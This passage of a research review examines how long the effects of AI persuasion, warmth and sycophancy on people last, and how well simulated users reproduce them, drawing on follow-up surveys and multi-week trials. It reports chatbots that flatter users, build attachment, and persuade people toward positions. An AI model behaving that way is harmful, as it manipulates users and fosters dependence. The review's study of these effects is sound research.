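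Chen, Xu and colleagues also looked for the causes of 180 purchases and similar decisions. More than 60% of them seemed to depend on something from more than three days earlier. In one case, a user searched for the electronics brand Xiaomi, watched various videos and a live stream, and made a purchase 12 days after the search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified these chains of events, and people checked them. Having watched a video on the same subject doesn't prove that the video caused the purchase, but a simulation of a single session would leave out any influence from earlier sessions.

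The simulated users also resembled a "positive average person". Real users liked, shared or bought something in fewer than 10% of their opportunities, and the models overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. In customer service conversations, real users were often angry, while simulated ones were mostly neutral or pleasant. The simulated users were also too similar to each other. The typical difference between two parts of one person's record was 0.29 times the difference between two people for real users, but 0.7 to 0.87 times for simulated users, which made the simulated users hard to tell apart.

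Both faults could distort a study of long-term influence. A simulated user who never gets annoyed or loses interest will keep talking to a manipulative assistant, so the simulation may overstate how much influence accumulates. A simulated population of average people also contains few who are unusually vulnerable. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to target a group that made up 2% of its users. A simulator that underrepresents such differences between users could miss that risk entirely.

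### What the drift figures measure

OmniBehavior also compares how interests change over time. The researchers listed the topics of each user's interactions each day and compared the lists for consecutive days. Their drift measure is 1 minus the Jaccard index, which is the number of topics on both lists divided by the number on either. If someone's topics are cooking, football and cars on Monday and cooking, football and music on Tuesday, the lists share two topics out of four, so the drift is 0.5.

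The average drift was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for the synthetic ones, so on this measure real users' interests changed almost four times as much from day to day. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that synthetic users fail to reproduce how real users' interests change.

The comparison can't support that conclusion on its own, because the two groups were doing different things. The real users were on Kuaishou, a video app where a recommender offers a stream of varied items. The synthetic users came from LoCoMo, a collection of long generated conversations for testing chatbots' memory. People probably touch on more topics in an hour of short videos than in a conversation with a friend. To separate the effect of simulation from the effect of the activity, a researcher would need to compare simulated Kuaishou users with real ones, or generated conversations with real ones.

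The measure is also a poor indicator of lasting change. A man who alternated daily between watching only cooking videos and only football for three months would have a drift of 1.0 every day, the highest possible, although his tastes never changed. A woman who watched the same ten topics daily but replaced one of them each month would have a drift of 0.18 on the three days when a topic changed and zero on all the others. Her average would be below 0.01, although she would have replaced almost a third of her interests by the end.

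Even a lasting change in topics could have come from interests the users developed by themselves or from the recommender showing them different videos. There was no comparison group without the recommender, so the 0.63 mixes natural change, induced change and ordinary variety. The figures are a good reason to doubt that generated conversations resemble real use of a video platform, but they don't show that simulated preferences change too slowly under an AI system's influence.

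### Tests at a later date

Testing whether a simulator forgets at a human rate would require measuring people and simulated users right after a conversation and again later. Bang and colleagues made the closest comparison in another part of their study. They used a survey in which Americans answered the same 14 political questions twice, ten days apart, and also asked simulated respondents those questions twice.

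The real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B with the usual kinds of persona did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B mostly switched less often than people. Bang and colleagues reduced Qwen's rate to 7.4% by giving each persona stable traits, such as an interest in politics and particular disagreements with its party, and by making its answers less random. The same method made Gemma far too stable, with a rate of 0.4%.

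The simulated respondents' two answers were independent draws from the same prompt, with no ten-day gap between them, real or described. The test therefore measures how consistent a persona is when nobody has tried to persuade it. Inconsistency can still look like forgetting, because if a researcher follows only the personas that an assistant seemed to persuade, some will switch back by chance at the next measurement and the effect will appear to decay.

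Other studies cover years, but only changes that happened naturally. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) gave models people's answers from a US survey that began in 1986 and asked the models to predict the same people's answers in 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether it could predict change, since repeating a person's previous answer is correct whenever the answer stayed the same. The researchers estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power in training, although they tested only models without the later training that makes a chatbot. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which looked at whole countries, found that models' predictions for different years were too close together, and that the models predicted the direction of large shifts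 better than their size.

We found no study that directly tests whether simulated users lose an AI-induced belief or preference at the same rate as people, though one may exist. The comparisons described here either stop when the conversation ends or measure change that no AI system was trying to cause.

Existing human data could support a first comparison. Bang and colleagues used survey data from the control group of an experiment on the lasting effects of newspaper opinion pieces, so simulating the people who read the pieces would be a natural next step. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) measured people's moral leanings before, right after and two weeks after they talked with a chatbot. After two weeks, a shift toward following moral rules had partly faded, while a shift toward judging actions by their results showed no significant decline. A researcher could give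 simulated users the same conversations, simulate the two weeks, and compare how much of each shift remained in simulated and real users.

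## Follow-up studies after a single conversation with an AI

People who change their minds while talking with an AI system often drift back toward their original views over the following months. Researchers measure this by surveying the same people again later. These surveys provide human data on how much of the change people retain, which the simulations above lack. The figures vary widely with the topic and the method of calculation.

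### Five to ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. In three of its experiments, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, messaged a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, or a person. The human partners ranged from ordinary survey participants to champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

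In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from these experiments rated the same policies again. The median gap was ten months overall, but five months for one of the three experiments. The effects below are differences from the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
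|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 15% of the AI models' immediate effect remained at follow-up (14% in the paper), compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect. The AI models' effect was still larger by 1.5 points, but the results don't establish that persuasion by AI is more durable, because the interval for human persuaders extends to 26% of their immediate effect.

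About 69% of the 4,055 people in the three experiments returned. They may differ from those who didn't, for instance by caring more about politics. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human, which makes the comparison between the two groups more trustworthy. The AI models' advantage also held when the researchers reweighted the sample to correct for dropout, and when they calculated bounds on how much the missing answers could have mattered. These checks give less assurance that the 1.9-point effect would also hold for people who didn't return.

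Many participants took part several times, averaging about four conversations each. The conversations were usually about different policies, but some people discussed the same policy in more than one experiment. The result is therefore close to the effect of one conversation per topic on people who had some practice with the format.

A fourth experiment measured behavior. An AI or a canvasser encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1 and could again donate part of it, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations.

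These results don't show whether the effect on donations faded faster than the effect on opinions. The AI's original advantage over the canvassers was 14.7 pence. If it had faded at the same rate as the opinions, 15% of it, or 2.2 pence, would have remained. The researchers estimated the later advantage at 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, which is too wide to distinguish 2.2 pence from zero.

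### Shorter follow-ups

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger share of the effect remained after one month. UK adults talked about politics with one of several models, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. For GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in a set of conversations covering ten issues, and 42% in a separate set covering hundreds.

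The figure for an election depends on how researchers calculate it. In a US experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025, about 2,300 people talked for some eight minutes with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference between the candidates before the conversation (t₀), right after it (t₁) and more than a month later (t₂). The researchers then fitted this equation:

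t₂ − t₀ = a + b(t₁ − t₀) + c·t₀

The slope b is their estimate of retention. It is 1 if people keep all of their immediate change, and 0 if the immediate change is unrelated to their views at follow-up. For candidate preference, b was 0.34. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that the 16% who didn't return had gone back to their original views.

In the researchers' own simulations, this method detected persistence in 85% of cases, while a direct comparison of the groups at follow-up detected it in only 41%. But the slope counts every change a person made during those eight minutes, including any the AI didn't cause. If someone gives a careless first answer, corrects it after some thought and sticks to the correction, it will look as if the AI durably changed their preference.

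In the direct comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two methods' results differ more for voting intentions. For the probability of voting for Trump, the slope was 0.63, but the difference between the groups had shrunk from 2.2 percentage points to 0.04. For Harris, the slope was 0.50, but nearly all of the original 3.1-point difference remained. Effects this small are hard to measure a month later, so the slopes are more stable, but they measure something slightly different from the direct comparison.

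Participants might also repeat their earlier answers because they recognize the study. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, disguised the follow-up to avoid this. Walter had 811 Americans discuss US support for Ukraine with a chatbot that either argued for a middle position or avoided changing their views. About a month later, 70% of them completed what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new design and extra questions. The effect was still statistically significant. However, Walter had instructed the comparison chatbot to make people more confident in their existing opinions, so part of the difference may have come from that chatbot.

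*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, measured the same people's attitudes right after the conversation and again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. In the first experiment, 632 Americans either discussed legalizing the sale of kidneys with GPT-3.5, which argued in favor, or wrote down their own views on it. The gap between the groups was 0.42 standard deviations at first, then 0.26, 0.14 and 0.13.

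Sheen concludes that the change lasted eighteen weeks, because people who had talked with the chatbot were still more favorable than they had been at the start. But the differences between them and the control group at seven and eighteen weeks were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the number of people who returned gives an interval of about −0.1 to 0.4 for the difference at eighteen weeks, so the effect could have disappeared or remained almost intact.

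Two other studies found no measurable decay. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later.

The other study is much smaller. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of some of the acts. When 47 of them returned about two weeks later, the shifts in their ratings were slightly larger than they had been at first, but the increase was not statistically significant.

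The chatbot in that study argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same thing again, even without persuasion. Ratings of the acts in the control condition started near the middle on average, so that condition doesn't fully control for this tendency. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule out this explanation. An overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts disappeared within the two weeks, so only some of the changes in this small study lasted.

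| Work | Topic | Time since the conversation | People | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney sales | 1 week | 499 of 632 returned | 62% |
| Sheen, second experiment | Kidney sales and free trade | 1 week | 678 of 867 returned | 36%, not significant |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | 47 of 53 returned | No measurable decay |
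| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK politics | 1 month | From an experiment with 29,560 | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 84% of about 2,300 returned | 34%, or about 25% by stricter methods |
| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney sales | 7 weeks | 449 of 632 returned | 33%, not significant |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | 2,190 at the start | About 100% |
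| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney sales | 18 weeks | 350 of 632 returned | 31%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policies | Median 10 months | 2,782 returned | 15% |

### Half-lives, and why the figures do not form one curve

Researchers who build a simulated user would like to turn such figures into a rate of forgetting. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the same fraction of the remaining effect disappears every month. If 1.9 of 12.9 points remain after ten months, the share left after t months is:

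(1.9 / 12.9)^(t/10) = 0.147^(t/10)

The effect's half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half, is 10 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.147, or about 3.6 months. About 83% of the effect should remain after one month. Across the interval for the ten-month effect, 0.4 to 3.3 points, the half-life ranges from about two to five months, and the share left after one month ranges from 71% to 87%.

The measured one-month figures for political opinions are far lower. Extrapolating from one month to ten also fails. If 36% to 42% of an effect survives each month, its half-life is about three weeks, and less than 0.02% should remain after ten months.

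| | Left after 1 month | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, in two separate sets of experiments | 36–42% | 15% |
| Exponential decay fitted to the ten-month figure | 83% | 15% |
| Exponential decay fitted to the one-month figures | 36–42% | Less than 0.02% |

One explanation is that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. For example, a little over half of it might disappear within weeks while the rest fades with a half-life of around six months, which would fit both measurements. Differences between people could also explain them. If half of the people lose the whole change in the first month and the other half keep all of it, average retention is 50% after both one month and ten months, even though no individual retains 50%.

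But the two measurements come from different experiments, and the mismatch may have nothing to do with how the effect fades over time. The 2025 figures are for GPT-4o, which used one of eight persuasion strategies, while the 2026 experiments used several newer models that all relied on supplying information. The policies also differed, and so did the political news between the conversation and the follow-up. The ten-month figure also includes people who returned after about five months.

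Retention is a ratio, so it is less stable when the immediate effect is small. A one-point difference at follow-up is 8% of a 12.9-point immediate effect but almost half of a 2.2-point one. Studies also calculate the ratio in different ways, as the election experiment shows. Even Sheen's two experiments, which used similar short conversations and the same one-week gap, found retention of 62% and 36%.

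Researchers would have to measure people at several dates after the same kind of conversation to trace the curve of decline. Sheen's first experiment did this. Its figures of 62%, 33% and 31% look like a fast decline followed by a slow one, but the last two are too imprecise to confirm that pattern.

The choice of figure makes a large difference to a simulation. The simulated office worker described earlier rated shares at 40 before her conversation and 70 afterwards. After thirty days, she would rate them at 65 if a researcher set her forgetting by the ten-month half-life, but at 51 to 53 if the researcher used the one-month figures.

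### Why some changes last longer

Psychologists have long suspected that a change of opinion lasts longer if the person thought hard about the arguments. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes careful evaluation of arguments from reliance on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. People who work through an argument connect it to other things they know, so they can recall more of it later to support their new opinion. *Personality and Persuasion* (Haugtvedt and Petty, 1992) found that people who enjoy thinking and people who don't formed similar opinions of a product after seeing an advertisement, but two days later the people who enjoy thinking had kept more of their new opinion.

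Conversation might encourage this kind of thinking, because people have to put their own views into words and respond to replies. Sheen gives this as the reason to expect lasting change from chatbots. But neither experiment in the thesis includes a group that only read the arguments, so they can't show whether conversation made the change more durable. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two formats in 2025 and found that GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a written message and by 41% more in conversation. This comparison measured immediate effects, and the larger effect may fade just as quickly.

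The 2026 experiments give some reason to doubt the theory. The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people therefore had less opportunity to question the AI models' claims. If so, the theory would predict that the AI models' effects decay faster than those of human persuaders. They didn't observe faster decay, but their estimate for human persuaders is too imprecise for this to be strong evidence against the theory.

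In Sheen's second experiment, people who remembered the conversation more vividly after a week had changed their views slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. People may have remembered the conversation vividly because it changed their minds, so the correlation doesn't show that vivid memories make a change last.

### Corrected facts and shifted evaluations

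The subject of the conversation may matter as much as the thinking it provokes. Many conspiracy theories rest on a few specific claims. Someone who believes a photograph proves a government plot, and then learns it shows something else, has lost a reason for the belief and won't get it back just because two months pass. A view on immigration or a presidential candidate usually depends on many considerations, and one conversation adds only a few more. This could explain why the conspiracy study found no decay while the political studies found a lot.

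This explanation has two problems. First, corrections don't always last. *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey et al., 2022) found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the virus, but the improvement did not persist. Second, the unconstrained political chatbots in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and most of their effect still disappeared. If facts do help a change last, it may be because they answer the person's own reasons, as they did in the conspiracy study, rather than because there are many of them.

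People can also keep an opinion after they forget the facts that produced it. *The Responsive Voter* (Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau, 1995) found that people soon forgot most of what they had read about two candidates, but their opinions of the candidates still reflected it. The paper attributes this to people adjusting a running impression as they read and then discarding the details. A voter may therefore keep a slightly better opinion of Harris without remembering any of the AI's arguments.

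Moral judgments don't clearly belong to either group. The shifts Teng and colleagues measured seem to be evaluations, but the ones about immorality didn't fade within two weeks. In the separate experiment with morally programmed chatbots described earlier, one moral shift partly faded over the same period and another did not. Two weeks may be too short to tell.

### Reminders and counterarguments

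What people hear after the conversation can preserve or remove its effect. Few Americans hear much about kidney sales in an ordinary week, but a voter in the autumn of 2024 could hardly avoid hearing about Harris and Trump. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, gave people competing political messages at different times. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who formed firmer opinions when they received the first message were more likely to keep them.

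An effect can also disappear without anyone forgetting anything. Suppose a conversation raises people's support for a policy from 60 to 70 points while the control group stays at 60. A popular documentary then brings both groups to 75. The induced change is now zero, because these people would have reached 75 without the AI, but nobody has returned to their old opinion. A simulated user whose opinion fell from 70 back to 60 would match the measured retention, even though real people's support rose to 75.

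What people do after a conversation can also sustain its effect. For example, someone who becomes more favorable to a policy may start reading articles that support it. Follow-up surveys measure the conversation's total effect by a certain date, including any effects of this kind, but they don't separate the part due to memory from the part due to what people did or heard in between.

### The sleeper effect

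The effect of persuasion occasionally grows with time. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) reports that after American soldiers watched a film about the Battle of Britain, some of their opinions had shifted further at nine weeks than at five days. The book calls this a "sleeper effect".

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, studied one possible cause, the credibility of the source. They gave students identical articles under the names of trusted and distrusted sources. An article on atomic submarines carried the name of either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because more students now agreed with the distrusted sources. Kelman and Hovland (1953),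 in *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*, found that the difference returned when they reminded people who the speaker had been. The students had apparently stopped connecting the source with the argument, rather than forgotten the source.

The sleeper effect is hard to produce. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects: III* (Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, 1988) reports that it appeared reliably when people paid attention to the arguments and only afterwards learned of a reason to distrust them. The paper proposes that the doubt then fades faster than the message.

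Something similar could happen with AI. A person might dismiss an argument because it came from a chatbot, then find it plausible some weeks later, after forgetting where it came from. The studies above are poorly suited to detecting this. Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weren't told that their partner was an AI, so they had no clear reason to discount what it wrote. Lin and colleagues point out that their slope excludes sleeper effects by design, because it measures how much of an immediate change remains. Teng and colleagues did find one delayed change. After the chatbot had argued for stricter standards, participants wanted harsher punishment, but this appeared only at the two-week follow-up. That analysis included at most 26 people and was one of several, so the result could easily be due to chance.

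A simulated user could reproduce a sleeper effect only if its memory stored the argument separately from the reason for doubting it, and the reason for doubt faded faster than the argument. The effect cannot occur under a rule that shrinks every induced change toward zero.

### The second, tenth and fiftieth conversation

None of these studies measures how a person responds when an assistant returns to the same subject. To predict that, researchers would also need to know how much each further conversation adds, and whether an effect renewed by several conversations fades at the same rate as the effect of a single one.

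Suppose someone has one conversation a month about the same policy, and each adds 12.9 points to whatever remains of the earlier effects. If 83% of the total remains from one month to the next, as the ten-month half-life implies, the total right after the tenth conversation is more than 60 points, compared with about 21 points if 40% remains. Neither calculation includes habituation or the limited room left to move on a 100-point scale.

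Repetition could also make the assistant more persuasive. By the fiftieth conversation, a person may trust an assistant that has helped with other things, whereas participants in these experiments had no such history with the AI. But the person may instead trust it less after noticing that it always argues for the same side. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Their participants each had several conversations, but mostly about different policies, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant keeps returning to the same one.

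## Trials of repeated conversations over weeks

In several recent trials, the same people talked with an AI system many times over three or four weeks. Some effects faded with repetition, some stayed level, and others grew or became detectable only after weeks. Most of these trials studied how people felt about AI and about each other, so they are more informative about attachment than about politics or shopping.

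### One month compared with one session

The closest comparison of one session with many comes from two trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In one trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 90% of them reached the last session. In the other, 1,506 different people had a single session, and 87% answered a survey about a month later.

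Both trials used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, and varied how strongly it tried to build a relationship with the user. At its warmest, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as though it cared about the user, while at its coldest it was formal and impersonal.

The researchers set the strength of this behavior inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector, on pairs of replies to the same message, one of which sought a relationship while the other avoided it. They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's own numbers partway through its processing:

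new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, and higher values made it warmer. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and its replies stayed coherent.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. In a simulated check, a request to change style partway through a conversation shifted the behavior of models with written instructions by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. Steering also made the model more sycophantic as λ rose, so the trials can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

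Each participant talked with one version of the model throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave about half of them an AI that could use summaries of their earlier conversations.

### Less engaging but harder to leave

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over 19 sessions, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. Habituation to the warm versions therefore accounts for only about half of the change, and a simulated user who tired of them but never came to like the cold versions more would not reproduce the other half.

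People rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this didn't change over the month. They seem to have tired of the warm AI's manner without finding it less useful. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an older experiment, published in 2021, in which Croes and Antheunis had people chat with a bot seven times over three weeks. Those people also liked the bot less as the weeks went by, and confided in it less.

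Attachment, by contrast, increased in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call "separation distress". These ratings rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. On average, they were 6 points higher with the warm versions.

However, the rise came from the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. In the first three weeks, the question was about a weekend's break, but in the fourth it was about the end of that access. The result is good evidence that some people minded losing the AI after a month, but weak evidence that their attachment had been growing steadily.

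The same problem affects another finding in the paper. For 23% of participants, liking for the AI fell over the month while separation distress rose, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Some of these people may fit the pattern only because the trial was ending. The comparison between the warm and cold versions of the AI is more reliable, since everyone lost access at the same point. It suggests that one more person will show the pattern for every 23 who talk with a warm AI instead of a cold one.

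The researchers also measured behavior. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay, and 44% stayed to say goodbye. Their odds of staying were about twice those of people who had just had a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of that group stayed.

### Effects detected only after repetition

Two other outcomes differed between the trials. The figures below are differences, in points out of 100, between people who talked with warm versions and people who talked with cold versions.

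| Outcome | On the last day of four weeks of conversations | About a month after a single session |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 1.3, not significant |
| Belief that AI systems are conscious | 4.9 | 0.9, not significant |

Each figure in the table is a fair comparison between warm and cold versions, but the difference between the columns does not establish that these effects need repetition. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter trial, so the difference could partly reflect who took part. Participants came from the same pool, but those who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for one conversation.

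The timing of the surveys also differs. People in the longer trial answered on their last day of contact, while the others answered after a month without any. A single session could have raised someone's interest in AI companionship by several points that evening, and the effect could have faded before the survey. This is plausible because Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a conversation's persuasive effect disappeared within months. Repeated conversations may therefore have created these effects, or may have kept renewing an effect that a single session also produces.

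Talking with a warm AI put people in a slightly better mood than talking with a cold one, by 2.5 points on average, but the effect shrank over the sessions. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social ties.

The published results don't show whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate. The researchers also ran weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas and charity donations with the AI, but they plan to report those results in a separate paper.

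### Twelve conversations about personal problems

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied flattery more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups. One group talked with an AI that agreed with them, one with an AI that stayed neutral and one with an AI that challenged them, while the fourth had no conversations. Participants in the first three groups had twelve conversations over three weeks, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that easy agreement could do harm.

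People usually preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. But people answered this question only once a week, after about four conversations, so the trial can't show whether the first conversation was enough to cause the difference.

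People in both groups felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. Their other reactions to the conversations, such as good mood and certainty, stayed flat or declined slightly.

Kirk and colleagues found the reverse. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points out of 100 per week, and faster with the warmer versions. The two measures aren't quite the same. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about feeling understood right after each conversation about a personal problem, whereas Kirk and colleagues asked weekly, combined the answer with a feeling of connection, and included many people who had been debating policy. The trials also used different models. Someone building a simulated user would have no good reason to treat either trend as a general rule.

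In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by the AI because they themselves changed, since the AI remembered nothing between conversations and couldn't have come to know them better. In the separate four-week trial, participants easily noticed when the AI remembered them, but its memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. Simulations that carry over only the assistant's notes, such as the one by Mehri and colleagues, leave out such changes in the user.

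The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the outcome was exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic AI seems to have affected how people felt about their social lives more than how much they socialized.

A separate experiment with 592 people found a possible early sign of this effect. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They also felt less need to discuss it further. A single session can measure these expectations, but not whether people are later disappointed by time with friends.

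### Choosing AI or human support

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

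| Topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The content of the conversations seems to affect preferences more than the habit of having them. Preferences stayed almost unchanged after a month of daily use when people kept to non-personal topics. In the free-choice group, which is the closest to ordinary use, preference for AI rose nearly as much as in the personal group.

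However, the personal group was already 11 points more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI before the first conversation, which weakens the comparison. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Excluding participants may have created the gap. The researchers left out more than half of the 2,539 people they enrolled, mostly for missing surveys or talking with the chatbot too little. They adjusted for people's initial preferences, but those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may also have been more likely to drop out of the personal group.

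The trial measured preferences only at the start and the end, so it can't show whether they changed on the first evening or gradually over the four weeks.

The same paper includes two single-conversation experiments, in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked with the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked with a stranger.

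Before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the stranger group already preferred an AI. Afterward, that preference had risen by only about 2 points in the AI group and fallen by about 17 points in the stranger group. This suggests that most of the gap between the groups came from people discovering that talking with a stranger was better than they had feared. The questions before and after differed slightly, so these changes are approximate, but they give little support to the idea that one conversation with an AI produces most of the monthly shift.

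An earlier paper by Fang and colleagues reports other outcomes of the 28-day trial. According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), emotional dependence and problematic use varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent.

### Four weeks on the same subject

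In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults had a ten-turn conversation with an AI model once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and the same topic throughout, which was climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. The trials described above changed the topic from day to day. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 completed the study and passed the quality checks.

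After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their original arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the AI seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. A companion analysis, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), found that people who were highly convinced of their original arguments mostly stayed convinced. Ratings of opinion change and of the AI's humanness fluctuated more.

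So people often reported that a conversation had influenced them without becoming less convinced of their original position. If each week's reported influence had lasted and added to the previous week's, conviction should have shifted more over four weeks. A simulator that adds up user statements like "you've changed my mind a little" would therefore overstate the cumulative effect.

But the trial is a limited test of persuasion. The researchers told the AI to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to persuade them of a particular position, and they encouraged participants to challenge the AI. The trial also had no comparison group without an AI.

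The first rating came after the first conversation, so the starting point already includes any effect of that conversation. Suppose someone's conviction was 90 before the trial, fell to 75 during the first conversation and stayed there. All four ratings would be 75, and the data would show no change.

In the companion analysis, participants who trusted language models more reported more opinion change, and trust was one of the best predictors of it. The title attributes persuasion to susceptible people, but the researchers didn't assign people to trust AI, and trusting people may just be more willing to say that an AI influenced them. The researchers also didn't follow up to check whether the reported changes lasted.

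### Accuracy with and without help

Repeated use could also change what people can do without the AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with an AI that tried to correct their mistakes, and then judged new items alone.

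| When people judged the items | Result |
|---|---|
| With the AI | About 21 percentage points more accurate than beforehand, on average |
| Alone, before using the AI that day | 6.8 points less accurate at week 4 than at week 0, not significant |
| Alone, after using the AI that day | 15.3 points less accurate at week 4 than at week 0 |

A single-session study would have shown the benefit of the AI's help but not the later decline. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, while people's accuracy on real ones held steady.

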